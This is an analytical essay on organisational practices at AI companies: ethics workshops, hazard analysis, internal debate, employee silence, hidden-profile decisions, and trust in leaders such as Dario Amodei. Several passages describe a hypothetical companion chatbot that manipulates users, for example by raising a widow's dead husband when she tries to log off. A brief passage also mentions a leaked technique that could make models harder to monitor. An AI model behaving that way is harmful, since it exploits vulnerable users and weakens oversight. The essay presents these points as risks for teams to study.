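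The expansion step challenges the team's view. A facilitator reads out a story about the team's technology five or ten years from now, which ends on a cliffhanger, and participants then argue with each other in the roles of the people affected. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a full script in which a Dublin company learns in 2034 to steer rain clouds towards a country suffering from drought. Six weeks after the launch, the rain has swept away topsoil, a neighbouring area is getting much less rain, and farmers in another country are losing their honeybees. Participants prepare statements as farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a United Nations spokesperson, and hold a mock public hearing. Afterwards they discuss what each party cared about most, where their interests conflicted, and what each should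 do now. The accompanying analysis raises the farmers' lack of consent and suggests launching at a small scale until the developers understand the effects.

For the chatbot team, the story might be about a widow who has talked to her companion chatbot every evening for six years. Her daughter, who manages her affairs, asks the company to erase the chatbot's memory, and the widow begs the company not to. One participant could play a neighbour the widow has complained about to the chatbot for years. He has never used the product, but the company holds a long record of his behaviour. Even a team that had thought carefully about its users' consent may not have considered his.

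This step includes two more exercises. In one, based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", participants consider the arrangements as if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. In the other, they go through a list of types of harm and look for concrete examples in their own project.

In the evaluation step, facilitators introduce moral theories to help the team see a problem from different angles, and the team tries to resolve a conflict it has found. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user mentioning suicide could respond with more care the following week, but the company would be storing extremely sensitive information. Someone concerned mainly with outcomes might keep the record, while someone who puts consent first would want to ask the user. The team might agree to keep the record briefly, tell the user, and use it only for safety.

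The action step turns these conclusions into "responsibility objectives", which the team writes into documents that it already uses, such as its product requirements or quarterly goals. The chatbot team should leave with something like this:

| What the team will do | Who is responsible | How anyone can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Keep memory off until the user turns it on | Product manager | The product requirements and the launch version both have it off |
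| Test whether remembering a user's distress makes the chatbot prolong conversations | Two engineers | Results from a simulated month of use reach the launch review |
| Measure signs of dependence as well as return visits | User researcher | Both measures appear in the same weekly report |
| Let users see and delete what the chatbot stores, including about other people | Designer and an engineer | Outside testers manage it without help |
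| Ask whether under-18s should have memory at all, because the team disagreed | Team lead | Whoever decides on the release answers in writing by an agreed date |

The team would probably drop the question about under-18s if nobody wrote it down, since it cannot settle the matter itself.

A company can settle some of these points in advance. Microsoft has a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember users between sessions. It requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour, boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement", and stronger safeguards for young people. A team at Microsoft would start from those requirements but would still have to work out what entanglement looks like in its own product.

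### The argument for working with teams

Lange and colleagues defended the method in 2023. They argued that technology companies have a practical responsibility to consider the ethical and social setting of their products, because the law lags behind, and that shaping the norms of engineering teams is a key part of meeting that responsibility. They considered existing controls necessary, but argued that these do not fully shape a team's norms while it is designing something. They concluded that there was an opportunity for new kinds of intervention.

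Lange and colleagues take the responsibility as given, which seems reasonable, but their description of the law as a vacuum is out of date. Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the past year, and that the EU AI Act is moving into enforcement. But Lange and colleagues also pointed out that laws broad enough to cover new technology need interpretation, and Microsoft reports that uncertainty about interpretation remains. Even with a law against manipulation, the chatbot team might not know whether mentioning a widow's husband to her counts as manipulation.

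The claim about team norms is only partly right. Lange and colleagues cite the autonomy of Google's teams and a study of a Swedish software company, which found that innovation often comes from small groups at the operational level. This is good evidence that teams shape what a company builds, but weaker evidence that they shape its decisions about releases and customers. OpenAI's Model Behavior team noticed a problem with an update in April 2025, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Similarly, better habits of discussion in a Google product team would not have determined whether Google signed the Pentagon contract.

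Besides running workshops, a company can narrow the gap in existing controls by bringing in review boards earlier. Google said in 2020 that any employee could request a review of a new idea, and that its reviewers also checked the pipeline for risky projects. Microsoft says its reviews of sensitive uses now involve its experts earlier in development. It supported more than 450 of these reviews in the year to June 2026. Early review still leaves part of the gap, because a team makes many small choices without a reviewer present.

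If all this is right, companies have room for something new. It doesn't follow that this particular workshop works.

### What the workshops have achieved

In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness in separate work. By 2025 they had run more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants. They analysed these workshops in their 2026 paper but still had no formal evaluation of outcomes. They call their findings "practitioner hypotheses" and acknowledge that facilitators may judge their own work too kindly. Berkeley Lab's *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), which announces a talk by Ben Zevenbergen, one of the method's authors, is less careful. It calls the method "tried and tested", although it is clear only that the method has been tried.

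The 2026 paper is more useful as an account of how such sessions go wrong. It draws on facilitators' notes, workshop materials, interviews and observation of ten workshops, and identifies 24 types of failure. In one workshop, a senior manager presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. The junior staff stayed largely silent. The facilitators then had people write their answers before speaking and invited junior members by name, and by the afternoon some of them were challenging his points. Elsewhere, calling on quiet people produced reluctant, minimal replies.

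Facilitators also need to understand the technology. When one facilitator made a mistake about a system's architecture, several engineers visibly withdrew from the discussion. The team rejoined after a colleague with more expertise acknowledged the mistake and explained why the ethical point still applied. Other participants engaged with the ethics but left the responsibility to others, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in".

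According to Lange and colleagues, workshops whose objectives went into planning documents received sustained attention afterwards, while those that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect. This is plausible, but the more committed teams may have been better at both writing objectives and following them up. Written objectives can also become obsolete. One team shelved its objectives after a reorganisation changed the project, though other teams continued the discussion because of its presentation and internal website.

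The facilitators encourage teams to ask whether they should pursue some aims at all, but none of the five episodes the paper recounts in detail ends with a team abandoning a product or delaying a release. Lange and colleagues recognise that facilitators who win engineers over by presenting ethics as good for the product may lose the ability to question it. The facilitators also work for the same company as the participants, and they accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values.

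Teams volunteer for the workshops, so those most hostile to the idea are missing from the data. Making workshops compulsory might not help much, since even some people in volunteer teams asked whether the facilitators were going to block them. Teams nearing a major launch tended to postpone their workshops, so the fictional chatbot team, with ten weeks left, might well have waited until after its launch.

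Google could learn more with little extra effort. If more teams volunteered than it could serve at once, it could randomly choose which went first and compare the design changes that the early and waiting teams made over the next six months.

### Hazard analysis and how it fails

Hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, is an older way of getting a team to discuss harm. The team works systematically through the ways a system could cause harm before it does. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts one version, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA involves less discussion of values than Moral Imagination and more attention to who controls what.

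The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of what they can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a roofing company that wants to prevent deaths, identifies an unprotected roof edge as a hazard, and can put up fences only on the roof it is repairing. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They look for control actions that would be dangerous if someone took them, failed to take them, or took them at the wrong time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and write safety requirements to prevent it.

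For the companion chatbot, one loss would be damage to a user's mental health, and one hazard would be a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. A dangerous action would be bringing up the widow's husband whenever she is about to log off. When the team draws the diagram, it should see that its main feedback is the number of return visits and that it has no measure of whether returning users are well. OpenAI had a similar gap in its feedback in April 2025.

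Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin controller and text-to-image tools. They found that the main steps carry over to AI but need adapting, because models can be opaque, their capabilities are uncertain, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm. The method can also be slow. For the insulin controller, the lead author met with two researchers monthly for eight months.

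Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic asked people who work on complex systems how such exercises go in practice. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four in industry, three consultants and the instructor. This small 2022 sample came from personal contacts and referrals, so it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, which suggests that the failures they described were not caused by indifference.

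A consultant complained that some organisations do hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. Staff then get to voice their worries, but the company's plans don't change. Employees who suspect this could ask which design decision the last exercise changed.

An exercise can also fail because its participants lack the facts. A systems engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that other engineers sometimes withheld details from a safety team because they did not consider its members "technical enough". If the engineers who built the chatbot's memory did not mention that deleted memories survived in a backup, the others in the room would probably miss that hazard. Another interviewee said that colleagues usually left a designer out of these conversations "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know best how users will understand a feature. Google's facilitators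 also noticed teams discounting what designers and user researchers said.

Several obstacles come from the company itself. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make the company culpable. One participant had developed a new method of hazard analysis, and the company that tried it liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as a review ends, the team has to start again.

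To encourage reporting, one company invited employees to submit papers describing possible failures and paid a bonus to anyone whose predicted failure later happened. This at least avoids rewarding people for a clean record. But employees apparently get nothing if the company acts on their warning and prevents the failure.

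## Open debate and the reasons staff stay silent

Workshops and hazard analyses take place on set days and each cover one project. At other times, employees who have doubts about a release or a customer have to speak up themselves, often when someone senior disagrees. A manager at Anthropic says the company encourages this, and former OpenAI employees say open disagreement used to be normal there. People still withhold some of what they know or think, and an open channel for raising concerns removes only some of their reasons.

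### What makes a debate open

Open debate is argument about the company's choices that colleagues can see and join. How open it is depends on who can see it, who can start it, whether people may contradict leaders, and whether anybody has to reply. A company can do well on some and badly on others. When a chief executive takes questions on stage, everyone can watch, but a moderator may pick the questions. In a private group chat, any member can start an argument and criticize leaders freely, but the leaders can't answer because they can't see it.

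Companies that allow open debate can easily neglect to answer the concerns staff raise. Suppose an engineer posts in a channel with 3,000 members that a model should not launch until someone has tested it in long conversations. Sixty colleagues add a thumbs-up, the head of product never responds, and the model launches on time. The engineer doesn't know whether the head of product had a good answer or never read the post.

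In consultation, leaders choose the question and staff answer it, often without seeing each other's answers. If leaders survey staff on whether to launch a model on Monday or Thursday, an employee who thinks it shouldn't launch at all has nowhere to say so. Venting is complaining without asking for anything, as in "this launch is insane". It may relieve someone's feelings, but it gives a decision-maker nothing to accept or reject. An angry post can still be part of a debate if it contains a claim or a proposal.

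### What companies and their staff describe

Anthropic's practice is the best documented. Its staff keep "notebooks", personal Slack channels where they post what they are working on and thinking about. On a podcast in the spring of 2026, Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, likened them to a Twitter feed, according to Gupta in *‘Argue with Dario’*. He said staff could join the notebook channels of people in research and elsewhere and learn whatever they wanted. He also recalled an employee who disagreed with a comment that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made at an all-hands meeting. The employee wrote in Amodei's own notebook channel that they had not appreciated how he said it, and a big debate followed. Avasare said the company encourages staff to challenge leaders publicly and that this builds trust.

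On this account, an employee can start a debate that colleagues can see, and can challenge the chief executive. Reports conflict on whether everyone has a notebook. Gupta quotes Avasare as saying "not everyone has one", while Digital Today reports that every employee does. The difference matters little if anybody can post in Amodei's. Avasare mentioned no duty to reply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that Amodei answers employees' questions in his channel, but he apparently does so at his own discretion.

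Avasare is a manager praising his own company, and Gupta does not report what the comment was or whether Amodei changed his mind. The quoted complaint was about how Amodei had phrased something. An employee who can criticise the chief executive's wording may not feel able to tell him, in front of thousands of colleagues, that a major release should be delayed.

A former Anthropic employee partly supports management's account. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working there in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023. He recalls about forty people in the office and leaders who were very responsive to criticism. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Vendrov wrote down very little at the time and warns that he is describing one person's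 experience of a much smaller company. He also kept his largest doubts to himself, mostly for reasons other than a lack of ways to raise them.

The main account of open debate at OpenAI comes from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom the company fired around the beginning of October 2026. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Their praise is more credible than a manager's would be, because people in a dispute with a company have little reason to flatter it, though it also makes their dismissal more striking. They add that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This is apparently the late-July petition for a mechanism to slow AI development, which more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’*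 (2026).

Accounts of Google DeepMind come from staff and reporters. Alex Turner's attempt to stop the Pentagon contract suggests that staff there can start an argument in an internal channel but can't count on a reply from leaders. There is less evidence about Meta. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes AI researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing the danger of their work in September. Many talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a dozen employees across the companies. The report gives little evidence about whether Meta's staff are allowed to contradict their leaders.

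Little seems to be public about debate inside xAI. Digital Today mentions that Elon Musk, who runs it, wrote to Tesla employees in 2018 that communication should take the shortest path and ignore the chain of command. That was a rule for solving problems quickly at another company, and it does not necessarily protect someone who thinks the boss is at fault.

### Why people say nothing

Employees in ordinary workplaces often keep concerns to themselves. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. Many also thought that speaking up would do no good. The sample is small and the interviewees were not building AI, but both reasons also appear in accounts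 from AI companies.

Speaking out can be very expensive for someone whose wealth depends on their employer. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter warning that people who criticised their company in public risked losing equity they had already earned. Staff who speak up inside a company more often fear getting a reputation for being difficult or losing their job.

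The OpenAI dismissals show how fear can spread even if a company has done nothing improper. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three dismissed employees handled information, but did not disclose specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A research executive told staff in a memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator for which he was OpenAI's technical contact. Jasmine Wang says the stated reason for her dismissal was access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove.

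Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But staff decide whether to speak based on what they believe happened, and if they can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, the cautious choice is to avoid anything that might resemble it. Korbak and colleagues argue that when conduct that was normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. This is a good argument, although the main evidence that staff have become afraid is Korbak and colleagues' own word. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A written rule would help even if OpenAI can't discuss the individual cases.

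Research on psychological safety supports the idea that fear suppresses useful talk. In Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams whose members felt safer showed more "learning behaviour", such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. In *Psychological Safety* (2017), a meta-analysis of 136 samples with more than 22,000 people, Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and learning across many kinds of work. Most of this evidence is correlational, and part of the relationship may run the other way, because it is easier to feel safe in a team that is doing well.

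Employees who aren't afraid to speak can still stay silent because they believe it won't change anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. He told the New York Times, in an interview that Sherry relays, that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Agreement without action may discourage employees more than a refusal with reasons, because it gives them no argument to answer. The meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues, which linked speaking up more closely to perceived impact than to psychological safety, suggests that a company can't fix this kind of silence by being kinder to critics.

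Vendrov's silence is harder to classify. Within weeks he doubted both the company's commercial strategy and its high-level approach to alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). But the leaders listened to criticism, his colleagues were brilliant, and he knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. By December he had decided that he needed better arguments, because he couldn't win a debate with the ones he had. His doubts may have been wrong, but people often notice a danger before they can explain why it is one, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025 when they felt the new model was "off". A company that admires good arguments may therefore have to explicitly invite concerns that staff can't yet argue well.

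Engineers may also stay silent because they have little practice in raising ethical concerns. Lange and colleagues observe that engineering teams are used to criticising each other's work on efficiency, simplicity and scale, but that this skill does not carry over easily to social and ethical values. An engineer who would readily tell a colleague that the code is slow may not know how to say that the product takes advantage of lonely people.

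Pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that everyone else agrees, can keep people quiet even when they have a good argument and little to fear. On a team of twelve, for example, eight people might privately think a launch is too early. Each of them sees eleven silent colleagues, assumes they support it, and stays silent too, which helps to mislead the other seven.

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Prentice and Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking habits than they were themselves. Company directors are a closer comparison to AI company staff. For *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005), Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of American companies and found that they tended to underestimate how much fellow directors shared their worries about strategy. This made them less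 likely to voice those worries, and made failing companies more likely to keep the same strategy.

An easy remedy is for the team lead to take an anonymous poll before the discussion, so that the eight doubters find out they are a majority. A signed petition can do the same, but someone has to be the first to sign.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", researchers at several companies began to voice similar fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon's view was "what we've all been saying", so the members of that chat already knew what their colleagues thought. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the New York Times that people had been very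 scared of seeming alarmist in public. Leahy is an outsider and a campaigner, but that fear explains the chat members' earlier public silence better than pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that few others share their view. Colleagues outside the chat may have known less about what others thought.

### When nobody knows enough to object

A group can also make a bad decision without anyone suppressing a doubt. This can happen in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where each member's own information favours one option but the group's combined information favours another. The members can discover this only by pooling what they know.

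The fictional team from the previous section wants to give a companion chatbot a memory. Three people meet to decide whether to release it on Thursday.

| Who knows it | Reasons to release | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Trial users liked it; it passed every launch test; it fixes an old fault; a rival is about to launch something similar | |
| Only the tester | | In long conversations it discourages users from leaving; the launch tests contain only short conversations |
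| Only the engineer | | Switching it off again would take two days; it mixes up people who share an account |
| Only the support manager | | Some trial users were distressed when a fault wiped the memory; several "adult" trial users seem to be children |

Each person sees four reasons to release and two to wait. If they count reasons and vote at the start, all three vote for release. Between them, however, they hold four reasons to release and six to wait.

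An ordinary discussion may not reveal this. Stasser and Titus, who devised the hidden-profile experiment, explained why with a simple model in which a fact comes up if at least one person who knows it mentions it. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one person then comes up 40% of the time, but a fact known to all three comes up 78% of the time, because it goes unmentioned only if all three omit it (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). On average, each person hears 1.6 of the four reasons to wait that the other two people know. With their own two, that makes 3.6 reasons to wait against four to release. To change sides, a person would have to hear at least three of the four reasons to wait that they don't already know, which happens about 18% of the time. The real odds may be worse, since people who already favour release are more likely to mention the facts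 that support it.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When that candidate's strengths were scattered among the members, a setup known as a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information, and they talked far more about what everyone already knew than about what only some members knew. Most of these experiments used strangers and invented facts. A real team can look things up and usually has some idea of who knows what, so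 the effect at a company may be smaller.

The tester has weighed her two worries against four good reasons for the release, and she sincerely supports it. She isn't afraid to speak and doesn't think speaking is futile, so neither psychological safety nor an open Slack channel solves this problem.

Different discussion rules would help. Before the meeting, each person writes down everything relevant, including points that seem outweighed, and marks those the others may not know. Nobody says which option they prefer. At the meeting, each person reads out their marked points, and someone adds them to a common list that starts with the four shared reasons. The list has four reasons to release and two to wait after the tester speaks, four and four after the engineer, and four and six after the support manager. They discuss how much each reason matters only once the list is complete, and the most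 senior person speaks last.

Experiments support parts of this procedure. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned each other's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups brought up more of the information held by only one member when everyone knew each member's area of expertise. At a company, the chair could tell the meeting that the engineer is there to report on the off switch.

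The rules bring the facts to the team, but the team still has to judge how much each reason matters. It might fix the shared-account fault by Wednesday, decide that the other five worries are minor, and still release. Or the news about children might be enough on its own to settle the matter.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

When everybody agrees too easily, a company may appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they believe. This is convenient because nobody has to hold an unpopular opinion, but that may also make it less effective.

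Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared sincere dissenters with assigned devil's advocates in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view, while others included a person assigned to argue the same view. The experimenters also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that people facing a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss someone they expect to agree with them again after the meeting.

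Still, a meta-analysis by Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Nemeth compared devil's advocacy with sincere dissent.

Sincere dissent also helps with hidden profiles, even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if nobody initially favoured the best candidate, and better still if someone did. Disagreement probably makes people explain their preferences, which brings out unshared facts.

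For a release meeting, this suggests looking for someone who really objects, perhaps from another team, before assigning a devil's advocate. If nobody objects, the devil's advocate might do more good by asking each person what they know that the others don't than by inventing arguments against the launch.

### What openness costs

Open debate lets colleagues add facts to a worry, discover that others share it, and see whether leaders have an answer. Companies have to weigh these benefits against several risks, the most obvious of which is leaks.

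Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that The New York Times viewed the group chat about Coxon. The same week, people who had attended an OpenAI company meeting told reporters that Altman had said to staff that the company might slow down. Leaders who expect their words to appear in a newspaper will choose them more carefully. Leaks can also damage safety work. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model, that might make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues, who deny being its source, say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

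One reply is to restrict technical details and let staff debate everything else. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for something similar, a culture of open criticism that protected trade secrets. This should work for most decisions about customers, because staff can debate whether to serve an army without knowing how the model works. It works less well for a dispute over whether anyone can monitor a new model, since the restricted details are the main evidence. Another reply is that closing internal channels won't stop staff from talking. They already use encrypted chats and private dinners, where leaders can't hear their objections but reporters may still learn of them.

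Secrecy between teams is a separate difficulty, though there are good reasons for it. Vendrov remembers an FBI agent telling an Anthropic all-hands that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company. He now describes Anthropic as a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets", though he admits he has very little idea what happens there today. Avasare, who works there, says staff can read the researchers' notebooks. Both may be right if researchers leave the most sensitive work out of their notebooks. Barriers between teams keep even ordinary facts from being shared, which is how a hidden profile arises. A company can give a few people access to everything that bears on a release and have them collect the reasons from each team, but everyone else then has to rely on those few people.

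Growth makes open debate harder to follow. Anthropic had 2,500 employees in February 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and 5,300 by November, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. If one in five posts something each day, that is more than 1,000 posts, and hardly anybody will read them all. Anthropic already uses Claude to condense discussions from dozens of channels into a daily briefing, according to *Scaling Smarter*, a marketing piece by Slack, which sells the messaging software. This is sensible, but a summary of "key" conversations may concentrate on topics that many people are discussing and omit a fact that only one person knows. It may be better to debate each release among the people close to it and publish the objections and replies where everyone else can find them.

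Growth also changes who takes part in internal debate. Three former employees and two other people told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

A large audience can also be frightening. If a junior employee criticises a launch and forty colleagues reply within the hour, the employee may decide never to do it again, even if every reply is polite. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and notes critics' worry that such bluntness could make employees more closed off. Avasare's "big debate" could have been a fair exchange or a pile-on, and the employee who started it has not publicly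 described it. A company can reduce this risk by naming one person to answer an objection and asking others to add only new facts. Anonymous posting would also protect the employee, but it would make follow-up questions harder to ask.

Finally, a company can have a lively debate among people it chose because they agree. Amodei says he can be unfiltered with staff because "we try to hire people that we trust". A Washington Post report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes a "culture interview" that Anthropic used to screen recruits, even for back-office jobs. It also lists beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI superior to humans is inevitable and that the United States must limit China's AI development. Staff who share those beliefs can argue fiercely about how to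 build the next model without asking whether to build it. The experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that such groups do worst when their common starting point is wrong.

Staff can agree about the danger without agreeing with the leaders. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, and they alarmed the public because they took the risk so seriously. A company that hired people indifferent to catastrophe would get more varied opinions but probably fewer warnings. Screening for concern about the risk also doesn't produce complete uniformity. Vendrov remembers someone at lunch saying that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause they changed the subject.

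## Trust in leadership

Even at a company where anyone may argue with the chief executive, most staff will never see the contract, test results or investor's letter behind a decision, so they have to judge how much to trust the leaders who have. Staff who trust their leaders too little may think it dangerous or pointless to speak up, while those who trust them too much may think it unnecessary.

### What it means to trust a leader

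Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave the standard definition of trust in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). People trust someone when they are willing to be vulnerable to that person's actions because they expect the person to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for this expectation. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

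Suppose a chief executive tells staff that a new model has passed its biological weapons tests. An engineer who can't see the results has to judge whether the executive has the ability to recognise a weak test and the integrity to report a failure just as plainly. Benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the engineer, is less relevant here because the people at risk are mostly strangers. Colquitt, Scott and LePine combined 132 samples in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007) and found that ability, benevolence and integrity each contributed separately to trust. Staff may therefore trust a leader partly because she treats them well, even though this is little evidence of how she will treat the public.

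People can trust a leader they disagree with. In an interview transcribed on Cockatoo, one of the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic said that the two sides had valid disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". The speaker said it became very hard to stay because the others seemed dishonest and did not seem to hold the values they professed. The speaker is a competitor of OpenAI, but the distinction between disagreement and distrust is sound. An employee can lose an argument about a launch and still trust the person who overruled him if he believes she gave her real reasons.

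Loyalty means standing by a leader or a company when that requires sacrifice, and it can outlast trust. A loyal employee may defend a launch in public after he has stopped believing what his boss tells him about it.

Vendrov describes trusting a leader in the sense of the definition. In 2022 he was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely. "I speak to them regularly", the co-founder said. "They trust me." Vendrov writes that he decided to join Anthropic at that moment. Some months later, a near-stranger told Vendrov on the phone that he knew the co-founder well and did not trust him at all. Vendrov had no obvious way to check either claim.

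### Safe to speak, and worth speaking

An employee who raises a concern relies on leaders not to punish him and to act well on what they hear, but he may trust them to do only one of these. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to tell Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", but he later told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

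Employees can also stay quiet because they fully trust their leaders to act well. A support manager who notices that children are using a chatbot may not report it because she assumes that leaders so careful must already know.

Most research on leaders and employee voice concerns the fear of speaking up. *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. It compared transformational leadership, which includes inspiring people with a vision, with managerial openness, which means listening to ideas and considering them fairly. Openness was more consistently related to employees' suggestions for improvement, apparently because it made speaking up feel less risky. The link between leaders' behaviour and speaking up was strongest among the best-performing employees. A survey of restaurant staff cannot prove cause,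 but it gives some reason to think that listening to employees brings a leader more warnings than inspiring them does.

Detert and Treviño found in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010) that employees at a high-technology multinational formed their views on speaking up partly from leaders two to five levels above them. In three studies reported in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick found that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, and that their teams saw them as less open, communicated less freely and performed worse.

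*Trust in Leadership* (Dirks and Ferrin, 2002), a meta-analysis of 106 samples, found that trust in leaders correlated at 0.51 with job satisfaction but at only 0.16 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust also correlated at 0.35 with believing the information that leaders gave. This belief helps a company when the information is right, but the staff who trust their leaders most are probably the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

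### How Dario Amodei tries to earn trust

Dario Amodei's attempt to build this kind of trust is the best-documented one at an AI company. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that every two weeks the Anthropic chief executive talks to the company for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, working from a three- or four-page document. Staff call the meeting a "Dario Vision Quest". He says he wants to use these talks and his answers on Slack to earn a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening", which includes acknowledging problems and avoiding the defensive language that companies often need in public.

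This could work because staff can check some of what he tells them. If he says a product is losing customers, the sales team knows whether that's true, and a leader who is candid about such things gives staff some reason to believe him about things they can't see. The document also helps if staff keep a copy, since they can compare it with what happens later.

However, Amodei's talks show staff his vision more than his openness. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of a Washington Post report, relays that he encourages discussion at these meetings and that some outsiders who have dealt with Anthropic find its staff often repeat his positions. The staff may have been convinced by good arguments or may have learned which opinions are welcome.

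NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Has Only One Direct Report* explains how Amodei finds time to talk to staff about culture. He supervises only his chief of staff, while the executive team reports to his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. By June 2026 he estimated that he spent "probably half" his time on these talks. He said that without them, people hired from big technology companies would recreate the only way of working they know. But an engineer who has come to trust him through the talks still depends on a chain of managers he does not supervise.

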